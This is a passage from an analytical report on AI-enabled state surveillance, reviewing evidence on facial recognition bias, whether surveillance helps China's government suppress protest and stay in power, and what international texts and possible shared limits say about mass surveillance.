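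The clearest evidence of bias concerns retrospective searching. The National Physical Laboratory tested Britain's national search software with photographs of people who were not in the database. Quinn's *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* reports that the software wrongly suggested a match for 5.5% of Black people, 4.0% of Asian people and 0.04% of White people. Wilding and Booth describe a wrongful arrest in which the search software mistook a man of South Asian heritage for someone else, and police held him over a burglary 100 miles away, in a place where he had never been. The Metropolitan Police's statement that no false alert has led to an arrest covers only live scanning. The Home Office says it has tested a bias-free replacement for the search software, which forces can start using in 2027.

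Studies of American cities differ on whether police use of facial recognition widens racial disparities in arrests. The 268-city study found no increase in these disparities for violent offences. In *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests*, Johnson, Johnson and colleagues compared 1,136 cities in 2016 and found wider disparities where police used the technology. Because they looked at only one year, it is harder to tell whether the software widened the disparities or departments with wide disparities were more likely to buy it.

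### Claims from China and safe cities

The Chinese government's claim that AI makes the country safer rests mostly on its own crime totals, such as the 12.8% fall in criminal cases that Beijing Review reported for 2025. Like Croydon's, this is a before-and-after figure, and it covers the whole country with no comparison area. Recorded murders in China fell by more than half between 2000 and 2014, before facial recognition became common, so much of the long decline must have other causes.

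The totals are also hard to check. They count the cases police decide to open, and officials whose careers depend on keeping order have a reason to open fewer. Independent surveys of crime victims could show whether this distorts the trend, but researchers need official permission to run large surveys in China.

Cameras probably prevent some crime in China. They reduced theft in many of the places criminologists have studied, and Piza thinks operators can respond better when cameras cover a city centre more completely, as they do in many Chinese cities. The government could measure the effect quite easily. Counties bought their systems in different years, and the procurement notices give the dates, so researchers could compare crime in early and late buyers, much as the American team did with cities. They would need detailed local crime figures, which China does not routinely publish.

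Companies that sell "safe city" surveillance systems have made even bolder claims. Huawei said that crime fell by 46% between 2014 and 2015 in the parts of Kenya its system covered. Hillman and McCalpin, who compiled the database of Huawei agreements, compared this with Kenyan police statistics, which showed a much smaller fall in Nairobi and a rise in Mombasa. Huawei may have counted only certain districts, but it had a commercial interest in the result and didn't publish enough information for anyone else to repeat the calculation.

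A city that can't install all its cameras at once could, at little extra cost, get better evidence on whether they reduce crime. It could choose the order of districts by lottery and publish monthly crime figures for each one. Researchers could then compare districts that have cameras with those still waiting to estimate what would have happened without them.

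## Does AI surveillance keep governments in power?

AI surveillance probably helps the Chinese government prevent some local protests. Nobody has shown that it has kept any national government in power, and the argument that AI could make tyranny permanent depends on that larger claim. Most of the evidence predates 2021, so it concerns databases, cameras and early facial recognition, not software that can interpret images or text.

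### Unrest and police purchases

The best study of the question is *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues. They asked whether unrest leads Chinese police to buy facial recognition, and whether those purchases then reduce unrest.

The economists took their record of unrest from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports. It listed 9,267 local events in China between 2014 and 2020. About a quarter were protests, and the rest were demands or threats, such as a demand for a change of policy or a threat to boycott. To find purchases, the economists searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for deals between security agencies and facial recognition companies. One police department in Heilongjiang province had ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

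When a prefecture, an area usually centred on a city, had more unrest than usual, its police bought more facial recognition over the next three months. The unrest may not have caused the purchases, because a fast-growing city may have both more disputes and more money for its police. The economists therefore looked at unrest linked to the weather. On days when there was unrest elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder helped to predict whether a given place would have some too. A thunderstorm is unlikely to change a police budget, so this comes close to an experiment. Purchases also rose after weather-linked unrest, which suggests that the unrest caused them.

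It is harder to tell whether the software worked. Police buy most of it where they expect trouble, so the cities with the most facial recognition could also have the most protests, even if it prevented many. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how much unrest rose in different places when the weather favoured it. Their estimate implies that weather that would normally bring four extra incidents to a city would bring about three if its police had bought substantially more facial recognition (one standard deviation more). Where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the number of extra incidents fell by about half. Cameras without facial recognition had no clear effect.

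The estimate of one quarter is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from almost no effect to a cut of about half. In two of the study's four versions, it narrowly misses statistical significance. The economists' checks are more reassuring. Purchases by hospitals, schools and other bodies without a security role made no clear difference, so the effect doesn't seem to come from some cities being richer or keener on technology. The result also hardly changed when the economists accounted for police hiring. But a police force that spends heavily on AI may also recruit more informants, who don't appear in hiring figures.

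Police departments hired fewer officers a year after buying facial recognition, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This is some of the first evidence for Amodei's claim that AI can replace the people a repressive government needs, though the departments were still far from operating without police.

The companies benefited too. After its first contract with a security agency in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company produced about 10 more software products within two years, an increase of 48.6%. About half of them were for commercial customers, and the companies also became more likely to export. Beraja and colleagues see a loop in which spending on repression funds better AI, which in turn strengthens repression. But counting products is a rough measure of progress, since a modest new program counts as much as a breakthrough.

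The economists write in the paper's summary that AI innovation "entrenches the regime", which is more than their data can show. The Communist Party stayed in power throughout the period, so there was no change of government to explain. The economists left out national events. They also compared places within the same quarter, so a crisis that raised unrest equally everywhere would barely affect their results. That is the kind of crisis most likely to threaten the party. They acknowledge in a footnote that their findings don't mean China's stability "(yet)" comes primarily from AI.

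### More arrests, less welfare

Better information may also change how a government treats people who never protest. Rulers who can't tell which citizens might threaten their rule have to keep most of them fairly content, for instance by paying for pensions and hospitals. Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that digital surveillance lets rulers arrest the few people likely to organise a protest and spend less on everyone else.

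Xu tested this on the Golden Shield project, which Chinese police completed earlier in some places than in others. By 2005, about 40 prefectures had finished the first phase, which was mainly databases, identity checks and internet monitoring. Xu estimates that over the next two years, counties in those prefectures spent 4% to 12% more on police, prosecutors and courts than they otherwise would have. Their welfare spending grew more slowly than elsewhere.

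A later phase put street cameras in 660 pilot counties, where known political detentions nearly doubled. The increase was only about one extra prisoner per county every ten years, but the figures come from lists by human rights groups, which surely miss many cases. Arresting even one organiser can also stop a protest that hundreds of people would have joined.

By 2017 the gap between pilot counties and the rest had closed. Police may have already arrested most of the active dissidents, which would mean the system had succeeded, or people may have learned to hide from it, which would mean it was losing its value. Xu raises both possibilities but can't test them. A third possibility is that other counties had installed their own cameras by then.

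Xu's findings suggest that surveillance makes citizens worse off under a dictatorship, but they don't necessarily suggest that it makes the dictator safer for long. A county that holds back welfare spending saves money now but may create grievances that more arrests won't remove.

### What newer studies add

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, uses a much larger record, covering 136,330 protests in China. It maps cameras by running image-recognition software on 8.2 million street photographs. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. Cameras alone didn't reduce a city's total. Protests became rarer within about 200 metres of the most heavily monitored spots, but some seem to have moved a few streets away. These results fit the conclusion of *AI-tocracy* that cameras matter mainly when software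 can identify the people they film. But the citywide result is only a correlation, so it is weaker evidence of cause and effect.

Surveillance may increase everyday obedience only temporarily. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, used two Chinese pilot projects that happened to coincide with national surveys. New surveillance made people more compliant, but they gradually got used to it and reassessed the risk of breaking rules. Strengthening the surveillance did not restore the initial effect. Fear may fade more slowly among activists, because organising a protest is much more dangerous than ignoring a minor rule. Even so, a regime hoping to last for centuries could not rely on an effect that wears off within years.

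Surveillance might also help a government by making it more popular. *Keeping an eye on the villain* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied Chinese cities between 2014 and 2019 and found that crime fell more steeply where cameras were denser. People there also said they felt safer and were more satisfied with the government. Some may have been afraid to say otherwise, but safer streets can earn real support, and a popular government has less need to arrest its critics.

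In theory, surveillance can sometimes backfire. Nandong's *State surveillance and collective dissent* uses a mathematical model to show that surveillance can create a climate of fear but can also amplify dissent by giving citizens an opportunity to coordinate. The model does not show how often surveillance amplifies dissent.

### Informants and police labour

The political scientist Minxin Pei thinks outsiders have exaggerated the role of technology in Chinese surveillance. Pei's book *The Sentinel State* (2024), based largely on local government yearbooks, argues that the surveillance depends on labour and organisation. In an interview with China Leadership Monitor, Pei estimates that China has between 9.8 and 15.4 million ordinary informants, or about one person in a hundred. The share was similar in East Germany, but China's informants mostly report on local problems and the public mood,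 and only about 3% of their information concerns known opponents of the party.

Between 7.3 and 12.7 million people are on China's two main blacklists. Around politically sensitive dates, local officials may assign five people to watch a single important target. Doing this for a tenth of those on the lists would take roughly 4 to 6 million people, two or three times the number of uniformed police in the country.

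In *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State* (Cheung, 2024), Pei says China's surveillance system monitors known threats but can't predict new ones. The system could be overwhelmed if a deep recession raised the share of people likely to cause trouble from 1% to 2%. A recession would also leave less money for upkeep. Local governments pay about 85% of the cost of domestic security, and even keeping dust off facial recognition cameras is expensive.

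Chen and Zhan (2025), in *The Social Foundation of Digital Control*, compared four Chinese communities during the pandemic, when people needed health codes on their phones to move around. They argue that studies of the state's overall capacity overlook how differently local authorities carry out surveillance.

Pei makes a good case that China has not automated repression, but still considers the Chinese system more effective than East Germany's, partly because police can locate people as soon as they switch on their phones. The estimates of the number of informants are rough, and Pei admits that outsiders know little about how the high-tech part of the system works. That makes it hard to say how much of the party's control depends on technology.

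In *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, Weber (2025) agrees with Pei that police still have to knock on doors, but argues that the Chinese Communist Party wants machines to take over much of this work. AI agents (software that can act as well as advise) could cancel a dissident's travel bookings, and robots could patrol the streets. The technology company Lenovo has chosen the cities of Wuyishan and Yichang for a system in which agents carry out some of the city's decisions. When Weber wrote, people still set the goals and approved crucial decisions, and police robots could not arrest anyone.

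### The protests of 2022

In November 2022, ten people died in an apartment fire in Urumqi. Many Chinese people believed pandemic lockdown measures were partly to blame. Within days, thousands were protesting in several cities, some holding up blank sheets of paper. These were probably the largest anti-government protests in China since 1989, and they took place in a country with a vast camera network and health codes on people's phones.

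The protests began on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty, and Pei says the authorities in Shanghai waited for instructions from Beijing. Better cameras would not have sped up Beijing's decision. The lockdowns had also angered many people who were not on any blacklist, so police could not prevent the protests by watching the people who were.

Surveillance was more useful to the government afterwards. Police traced many participants, partly through phone location data, and the protests soon stopped. But in early December the government also dropped most of its lockdown rules, partly because of the protests and partly because the virus was already spreading too fast to contain. The change of policy was humiliating for the party, and surveillance had not prevented it, but the protests did not seriously weaken the party's hold on power.

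Other events have surprised the authorities since. In 2024 tens of thousands of students began cycling 65 kilometres through the night from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng for fun. According to Weber, officials monitored the rides for weeks and were still shocked. The Decoder reports that Pei told the Financial Times that the violent attacks which led to the latest camera upgrades had shown the system is poor at predicting the intentions of people who are not on a watchlist. *A Hidden Camera Protest Turned the Tables on China's Surveillance State* (Yuan, 2025) describes an activist who staged an elaborate one-man demonstration against the party in Chongqing before fleeing the country. None of these events threatened the party, which can evidently survive many surveillance failures.

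Gaps between China's databases also limit what officials can see, though the gaps are narrowing. Weber reports that two projects to link neighbouring provinces cover about 280 million people, a fifth of the population. Central leaders hope to see events directly, without relying on local officials who hide bad news. That could correct an old weakness of dictatorships. But the leaders could also lose a useful excuse, since people who now blame local officials may ask why a government that sees everything does nothing about their complaints.

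### Speech and protest in democracies

In democracies, the concern is more that people who feel watched will stop speaking or protesting than that police will arrest critics. Sania and colleagues say that mass surveillance has this chilling effect, but they cite other research rather than measuring it themselves. The best-known evidence concerns internet monitoring, not facial recognition. The legal scholar Jon Penney found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, which were legal to read, fell by roughly 20% to 30% after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in June 2013. But interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news, so surveillance may not explain the whole drop.

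Experiments can deal with that problem, but they are usually small. In a 2016 study of about 250 people, the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some participants that the government might be monitoring them. The reminder made them less willing to share opinions online that they thought were unpopular. This happened mainly among those who believed the monitoring was justified, which suggests that surveillance can silence people who support it.

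Evidence on whether facial recognition keeps people away from public events comes mostly from people's predictions about their own behavior. In a survey for the London Policing Ethics Panel, published in 2019, 38% of Londoners aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where police used live facial recognition. People often don't do what they say they will in surveys, and large marches still take place regularly in London, though nobody can see how many more people would have come without the scanning. Police could help researchers measure the effect by announcing scanning at some randomly chosen public events and comparing attendance, although doing this at protests would interfere with the right to protest.

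An elected government can also punish lawful political activity without any AI. Xu recounts that in 2004 Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela identified several million voters who had tried to remove him from office. It then distributed their names across the state bureaucracy in an easily searchable program. Their earnings later fell by 5%, and they became less likely to have a job. Chávez stayed in power until his death in 2013, but he also had oil money and many genuine supporters, so it is unclear how much the list helped him.

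### From fewer protests to permanent rule

It is plausible but untested that reducing local protests helps entrench a government. Small protests can grow into large ones, and arresting organisers early makes that less likely. But the Communist Party had governed for more than 60 years before facial recognition became common, so other things must explain most of its survival. Pei gives surveillance "only partial credit" and thinks that only insiders pose a plausible threat to Xi Jinping's rule. Caplan similarly thought that totalitarian systems were most vulnerable from within. None of these studies measured whether AI helps a leader detect disloyal colleagues.

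To test properly whether AI surveillance keeps governments in power, researchers would need to compare many governments over decades, including some that fell. Even then, they would find it hard to separate cause from effect, because secure governments can afford better surveillance and governments that fear losing power have more reason to buy it.

The evidence that surveillance could keep a government in power permanently is weaker still. An authoritarian government with a 2% chance of losing power each year would have an even chance of lasting about 34 years. If surveillance cut the yearly risk by a quarter, that would rise to about 46 years. This assumption is generous, because the figure of a quarter in *AI-tocracy* refers to local incidents, not to the fall of governments. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, the yearly risk would have to fall to about 0.07%, more than 95%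 below the original 2%, and stay there through dozens of changes of leader.

A loss of freedom can be catastrophic without lasting that long. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sets the threshold for a catastrophe at harm to about a tenth of humanity. China alone has about a sixth of the world's people, so it could count as a catastrophe if AI kept them from having any say in government for a few more generations. The studies of local protest make this outcome somewhat more believable, but they don't show that it is happening.

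These studies also can't rule out the future Amodei fears, because they tested much weaker tools. Facial recognition in 2018 could help police find an organiser, but it couldn't read everyone's messages or replace the officers who make an arrest. If AI began to do that work, a government should need far fewer informants and police, and researchers could look for that drop in the yearbooks and hiring records that Pei and the economists have already used.

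## What have states already agreed about surveillance?

In November 2021 all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted a non-binding text that rejects AI mass surveillance. China and Russia were among them. But states that monitor whole populations have continued to do so, and binding treaties leave governments a lot of freedom to decide how they watch their own people.

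### The UNESCO sentence

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) states that "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." This rule is much broader than the EU's bans. It applies to both governments and companies and has no exceptions for terrorism, missing children or national security.

The sentence on surveillance was added late. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which an expert group wrote after a consultation that produced more than 50,000 comments, doesn't mention surveillance in the matching paragraph. That paragraph sets only four conditions for an AI method, which should be proportionate to a legitimate aim, respect the document's values, suit its context and have a sound scientific basis. The draft's privacy section recommends data protection laws, impact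 assessments and independent oversight. A government could have defended a national camera network under these provisions by calling it a proportionate response to crime.

The ban entered the text during the next nine months or so, while governments were commenting on the draft and negotiating it. In June 2021 they approved UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which included the ban. The final vote came five months later, so they had ample time to notice the ban.

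IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) noted that some of these governments were already using AI for mass surveillance. They risked little by accepting the sentence, because states apply the Recommendation voluntarily and no court can enforce it. Each government reports on its own progress every four years. UNESCO helps countries assess their readiness to apply the text, but it can't inspect a police database or punish anyone.

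The Recommendation doesn't define mass surveillance either. Without contradicting the text, a Chinese official could say that Sharp Eyes exists only to catch criminals, and a British minister could say that police use camera vans only to find people on a list. The sentence on mass surveillance also begins with "in particular" and follows a general rule against uses of AI that abuse people's rights, according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*. A government could therefore argue that the sentence covers only surveillance that is already abusive.

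Opposing the sentence would have looked like an admission. UNESCO made it easier to accept by not accusing anyone. South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* reports that Gabriela Ramos, UNESCO's lead spokeswoman for the guidelines, called the technologies invasive but did not name the countries she had in mind.

The sentence still has some value, because the Chinese government can't easily dismiss opposition to mass surveillance as a Western idea it never accepted. But the people with the most reason to quote the sentence to their own government often live where doing so is dangerous.

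China formally supports the Recommendation, but the United States, the other leading AI power, did not adopt it. The United States had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and rejoined only in July 2023. Two years later, it announced that it would leave again on 31 December 2026.

### Treaties and resolutions

Other international texts are either less direct than UNESCO's or easier to satisfy.

| Text | What it says about surveillance | Binding? | China | United States |
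|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) | No "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy | Yes | Signed, never ratified | Ratified |
| UN privacy resolution (2013) | Surveillance can harm human rights, especially on a mass scale | No | Accepted | Accepted |
| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | No AI for mass surveillance | No | Accepted | Not a member at the time |
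| Global Digital Compact (2024) | Surveillance laws should comply with international law | No | Accepted | Accepted |
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | Countries must protect privacy, but may exempt national security | Yes, for countries that ratify | Not signed | Signed, not ratified |
| UN cybercrime convention (2024) | Police must be able to intercept messages in serious cases | Yes, once in force | Signed in 2025 | Did not sign in 2025 |

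The most important binding rule is in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has more than 170 parties and prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with privacy. A government can avoid "unlawful" interference by passing a law that permits it. "Arbitrary" is a harder test, because the expert committee that monitors the treaty says that even lawful interference must be reasonable in the circumstances. But the committee can only criticise governments, and China is not a party to the treaty.

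Brazil and Germany proposed the privacy resolution in response to Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance. An early draft referred to human rights violations that surveillance might cause. Democracies did most to weaken the text. The United States and some of its closest allies pushed for softer wording, and the final version refers to the "negative impact" of surveillance on human rights. The UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote and has passed updated versions since.

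In September 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of promises about technology. Governments agreed to make their laws on surveillance and encryption comply with international law, but this adds little because they already had to do that.

The Council of Europe's convention was the first international treaty on AI, and countries outside Europe can join it. Under Article 3, a country doesn't have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, but those activities must still respect human rights law and democratic institutions. An intelligence agency that used AI to monitor a city would therefore have to respect the right to privacy, but its government could exempt it from the convention's requirements, such as keeping records that would help people challenge the system. Governments must also consider whether to ban uses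 of AI that they judge incompatible with human rights, but the convention doesn't list any uses that they must ban.

The UN cybercrime convention requires each member country to give its police the power to collect data about specified communications in real time, and to intercept their content when investigating serious crimes. This is targeted surveillance, and many countries already allow it. But each country decides in its own law which crimes are serious enough for interception and whether a judge has to approve.

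The convention also requires countries to help one another gather electronic evidence of serious crimes, which it defines as those with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country that imprisons people for five years for insulting the president could therefore ask another to hand over a critic's messages. The other country may refuse if it has substantial grounds to believe the request is meant to punish someone for their political opinions, but the convention doesn't require it to.

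During the final negotiations in August 2024, Iran tried to delete a clause saying that nobody may interpret the treaty as permitting the suppression of human rights. The proposal failed by 102 votes to 23, with Russia and India voting for deletion. Many of the governments that voted to keep the clause also restrict speech at home. Like the UNESCO sentence, it lets them support a principle without letting an outside body judge whether they follow it.

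### China's rule against foreign surveillance

In September 2020 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, launched the Global Initiative on Data Security, a month after the US government announced plans to keep Chinese companies out of American phone networks, app stores and cloud services. The initiative asks governments to oppose "mass surveillance against other States" and the unauthorised collection of other countries' personal data. It also asks them not to take data stored in another country without permission, and asks companies not to build back doors into their products.

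This initiative covers mass surveillance only when one state conducts it against another. American agencies violate Brazil's sovereignty if they intercept phone calls there, but police in Zhangjiakou can track the city's residents without breaching the initiative. Under its terms, a foreign government that objected to this tracking would be interfering in China's affairs.

The initiative addresses a real harm, foreign surveillance, even if it also serves as an excuse for domestic surveillance. People watched by a foreign government have even less protection than people watched by their own, because they can't vote in the country responsible and can seldom sue there. Many governments object to foreign surveillance. The Arab League agreed a similar text with China in 2021, and five Central Asian countries did so in 2022.

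American limits, by contrast, often protect only Americans. Anthropic's contract terms, for example, prohibited mass surveillance of Americans but not of foreigners. Neither approach would fully protect people in Kenya, because Anthropic's terms would have let the Pentagon use Claude to monitor everyone there, and the Chinese initiative would let Kenya's own government do so.

China may also be breaking its own rule. In 2024, American officials said hackers working for the Chinese government had broken into US phone companies and taken records of a large number of Americans' calls. China denied it. If the officials are right, this was the kind of surveillance the initiative opposes. The United States has also spied on foreigners on a huge scale, so both countries would have to change their behaviour to comply with it.

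### The vote on Xinjiang

Governments disagree much more when they have to judge a particular country. In October 2022, after the UN human rights office published its findings on Xinjiang, the United States, Britain and several other countries asked the UN Human Rights Council to debate them, without asking it to condemn China or open an investigation. The council rejected the proposal by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions.

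All of those states except the United States had adopted the UNESCO Recommendation less than a year earlier. China voted against holding the debate. So did Pakistan, Indonesia, Qatar and several other Muslim-majority countries, although most of the people detained in Xinjiang were Muslims. India, Brazil, Mexico and Ukraine abstained.

The result is only a rough measure of what governments think about surveillance. The UN findings were mainly about detention and abuse, some governments oppose any resolution about a single country, and others depended on Chinese loans or trade. But countries split in a similar way later that month in the larger General Assembly, where 50 joined a statement criticising China's conduct in Xinjiang, 66 joined one defending it, and more than 70 joined neither.

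The UNESCO text is therefore little guide to what governments will do when a powerful state breaks it. China only had to persuade enough governments that discussing its surveillance was not worth the trouble, rather than persuade most of the world that the surveillance was acceptable.

### What a UN panel found in 2026

The UN General Assembly has since created a scientific panel on AI, whose 40 experts include two from China, two from the United States and one from Russia. In July 2026 the panel published its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, which found that adding AI to surveillance systems "has expanded the capacity for population-scale monitoring and societal control". Elsewhere in the report, the panel attributes this capacity to both governments and businesses.

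It matters that experts from such different countries published this finding together, but their governments haven't endorsed it. Members serve in a personal capacity, and the panel doesn't expect each of them to agree with every point. The finding is also quite cautious, since it concerns what AI makes possible, not how often governments do it or whether it keeps them in power. The panel relies on earlier research instead of new measurements and doesn't name any country as an example.

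The panel treats surveillance mainly as a threat to privacy, which fits the rights framing. It uses "catastrophic" for other dangers, such as criminals misusing AI in biotechnology or people losing control of autonomous systems. It comes closest to the permanent-tyranny argument when it warns that concentrating AI in a few companies and countries "could enable authoritarian capture". That warning is about who controls the most powerful AI, so it hardly applies to a cheap camera network in a small dictatorship.

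### The Geneva Dialogue

The panel presented its report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Delegations from 163 countries took part, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, identified four areas where views were converging, which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists:

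- AI could do a great deal for development, if countries weigh its risks and build the capacity to use it.
- Countries have very unequal access to computing power, data and skills, and need investment and cooperation to close the gaps.
- Human rights matter at every stage of AI's development and use, and children in particular need protection.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

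None of the four mentions surveillance, though speakers at the meeting did. In the human rights session, transcribed in the United Nations' *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, said AI was fuelling mass surveillance. South Korea's ambassador, Jihoon Cha, named surveillance as a harm alongside deepfakes, disinformation and discrimination. When the organisers surveyed the audience, the most common concerns were accountability and the effects of AI on children. Surveillance and police use of AI were also among the main concerns, but people who choose to attend a human rights session are probably more worried about surveillance than most delegates.

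Civil society groups wanted the co-chairs to go further and include bans on biometric mass surveillance and social scoring in the summary, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. They referred to a 2024 General Assembly resolution, which the United States proposed and no country opposed. The resolution calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot be operated in compliance with human rights law. The groups were asking governments to name those systems, which the areas of convergence don't do.

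Protecting children was easier to agree on than banning mass surveillance, probably because it mostly restricts companies, while a ban would restrict the governments taking part. The UN also excluded military uses of AI from the Dialogue, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. Delegates therefore had no mandate to discuss disputes like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

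Governments disagreed on whether to talk about human rights. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) examined their written statements and found that the one from the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in human rights law.

This split is less clear than it looks. Japan's statement didn't mention human rights either, and Japan does not defend China's surveillance. Uruguay and Brazil both belong to the Group of 77, and Brazil's representative asked for a broad view of human rights during the Geneva session. A joint statement from more than 130 countries tends to leave out whatever some of them dislike, so it doesn't show what each member thinks.

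States can also agree on a phrase but disagree about what it means. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, lists "safeguarding human rights" among the points that participants stressed. Chinese officials usually give priority to the rights to subsistence, development and security, and they argue that cameras protect the right to security. A Chinese delegate and a European one could both support the phrase and still disagree about whether surveillance in Xinjiang protects human rights or violates them.

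### The Freedom Online Coalition

Like-minded countries have written their own texts, the best known of which come from the Freedom Online Coalition, an alliance of 41 countries that promotes internet freedom. Its 2025 statement on AI and human rights, led by the Netherlands and Germany, lists arbitrary surveillance by governments as an urgent risk. Only 21 countries had endorsed the statement at its launch, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #75 Shaping Global AI Governance Through Multistakeholder Action*, though others could join later. China has never belonged to the coalition, and the United States, a founding member, announced in January 2026 that it would leave.

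The coalition's wording is narrower than UNESCO's, because rejecting "arbitrary" surveillance still allows mass surveillance that has a legal basis and a good reason. Britain, a member, would say that its facial recognition vans are not arbitrary, and Kenya, also a member, could say the same about the cameras it bought from Huawei. Even governments that make internet freedom part of their foreign policy were unwilling to use this statement to repeat UNESCO's flat rejection of mass surveillance, perhaps because they expect people to hold them to it.

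In July 2026 the Freedom Online Coalition timed another statement to coincide with the Geneva meeting. The coalition warned that AI increasingly threatens privacy and democracy, and asked governments to base their rules on human rights law, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI*.

The UN will hold its second Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, one of the new co-chairs is Jihoon Cha, the South Korean ambassador who named surveillance as a harm in Geneva. He could give surveillance more time on the agenda, but he can't report agreement on it unless governments that run surveillance systems are willing to discuss them.

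## Which limits on surveillance could states with opposed views share?

States that disagree about mass surveillance could probably agree to restrict how companies use facial data, protect children's data, set basic standards for police software and ban systems that give every citizen a single score. None of these measures would take much power away from a government that monitors its own population. Limits that would reduce that power, such as requiring an independent judge to approve surveillance, appeal mainly to governments whose courts already restrain them.

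### Agreeing without the same reasons

A European judge and a Chinese official could both want to stop a shopping app from collecting children's facial data. The judge might believe that children have a right to privacy, while the official might want to prevent fraud and keep citizens' data out of foreign hands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, some theorists accept a rule that people support for different reasons, while others want reasons that everyone shares or can at least follow.

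In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), the philosopher John Rawls asked how people with irreconcilable beliefs could live under one constitution. In an overlapping consensus, each group supports the same political principles for its own moral reasons. One group may support religious toleration because its faith requires it, and another because it values personal freedom. Each would still support those principles if it became strong enough to abandon them. Rawls contrasted this with a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only while it is useful. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century would have abandoned toleration once they were strong enough, because both thought a ruler should suppress heresy.

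Rawls was writing about citizens of a democracy, and his typical example of a modus vivendi, or truce, was a treaty between two rival states. By his standard, most agreements between China and the United States would be truces. A truce can still last if both sides know that neither would gain by breaking it, but that is hard to arrange when neither can see what the other is doing.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that people who disagree about principles can often agree on the result in a particular case and on a narrow reason for it. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific. Two judges with different theories of privacy might agree that police shouldn't keep a record of a bystander's face for a year.

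UNESCO's member states rejected mass surveillance without defining it. Sunstein's approach would instead start with details, such as how quickly police must delete the facial data of people who match nobody on a watchlist. Governments could settle that without deciding whether the whole system counts as mass surveillance.

In *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues applied both theories to AI. They argue that Europe, North America and East Asia can agree on practical rules without first agreeing on fundamental values. They also think misunderstandings, such as the Western belief that China has a single social credit score, cause more of the mistrust between these regions than people often suppose.

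Critics object that such rules may be too "thin", with so little moral content that they are empty or fragile. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues reply that a rule should be more robust if several traditions justify it independently. Their example is human rights, which Buddhists and Western liberals can both support despite very different views of the individual.

This reply is good when the parties disagree only about reasons, but weaker when one of them benefits from the conduct that the rule forbids. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues also cite the treaty banning nuclear weapons as a practical agreement between countries with different values, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it. A surveillance treaty could likewise easily attract only states with little to give up.

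### Seven possible limits

The value of any proposed limit depends on who would accept it, what conduct it would change, and whether outsiders could detect a breach. Governments haven't voted on binding versions of most of these limits, so the table shows their likely positions, inferred from their laws and behaviour.

| Limit | Who would accept it? | What would change? | Could outsiders detect a breach? |
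|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of children's data | Nearly everyone | Mostly company behaviour | Often, by testing apps |
| Limits on companies' biometric data | The EU, China and many others; the United States only in part | Commercial face scanning, and some data sales to governments | Often, through customers and regulators |
| Security and accuracy standards for police systems | Probably most states | Fewer errors and leaks | Partly, through laboratory tests |
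| Ban on general citizen scoring | Probably most states, including China | Little, apart from some local schemes | Yes, for a score that affects daily life |
| No mass surveillance of other states' populations | Many in words; few major powers in practice | A great deal, if states obeyed | Seldom |
| Prior authorisation and redress | Mainly states with independent courts | Who decides when police may search or scan | Partly, through court records |
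| Ban on mass surveillance as such | Nearly everyone in words; very few with a strict definition | A great deal | Partly; cameras are visible but software isn't |

Children's data is the easiest subject to agree on. American, Chinese and European law already give it extra protection. In June 2026 the leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, adopted a declaration on making the internet safer for minors. The following month the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes both.

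These rules mostly restrict companies. They can even increase identification, because a service that treats children differently has to find out which users are children. A rule that kept children's faces out of police databases would restrict the state much more. Police would object that they use facial recognition to find missing children.

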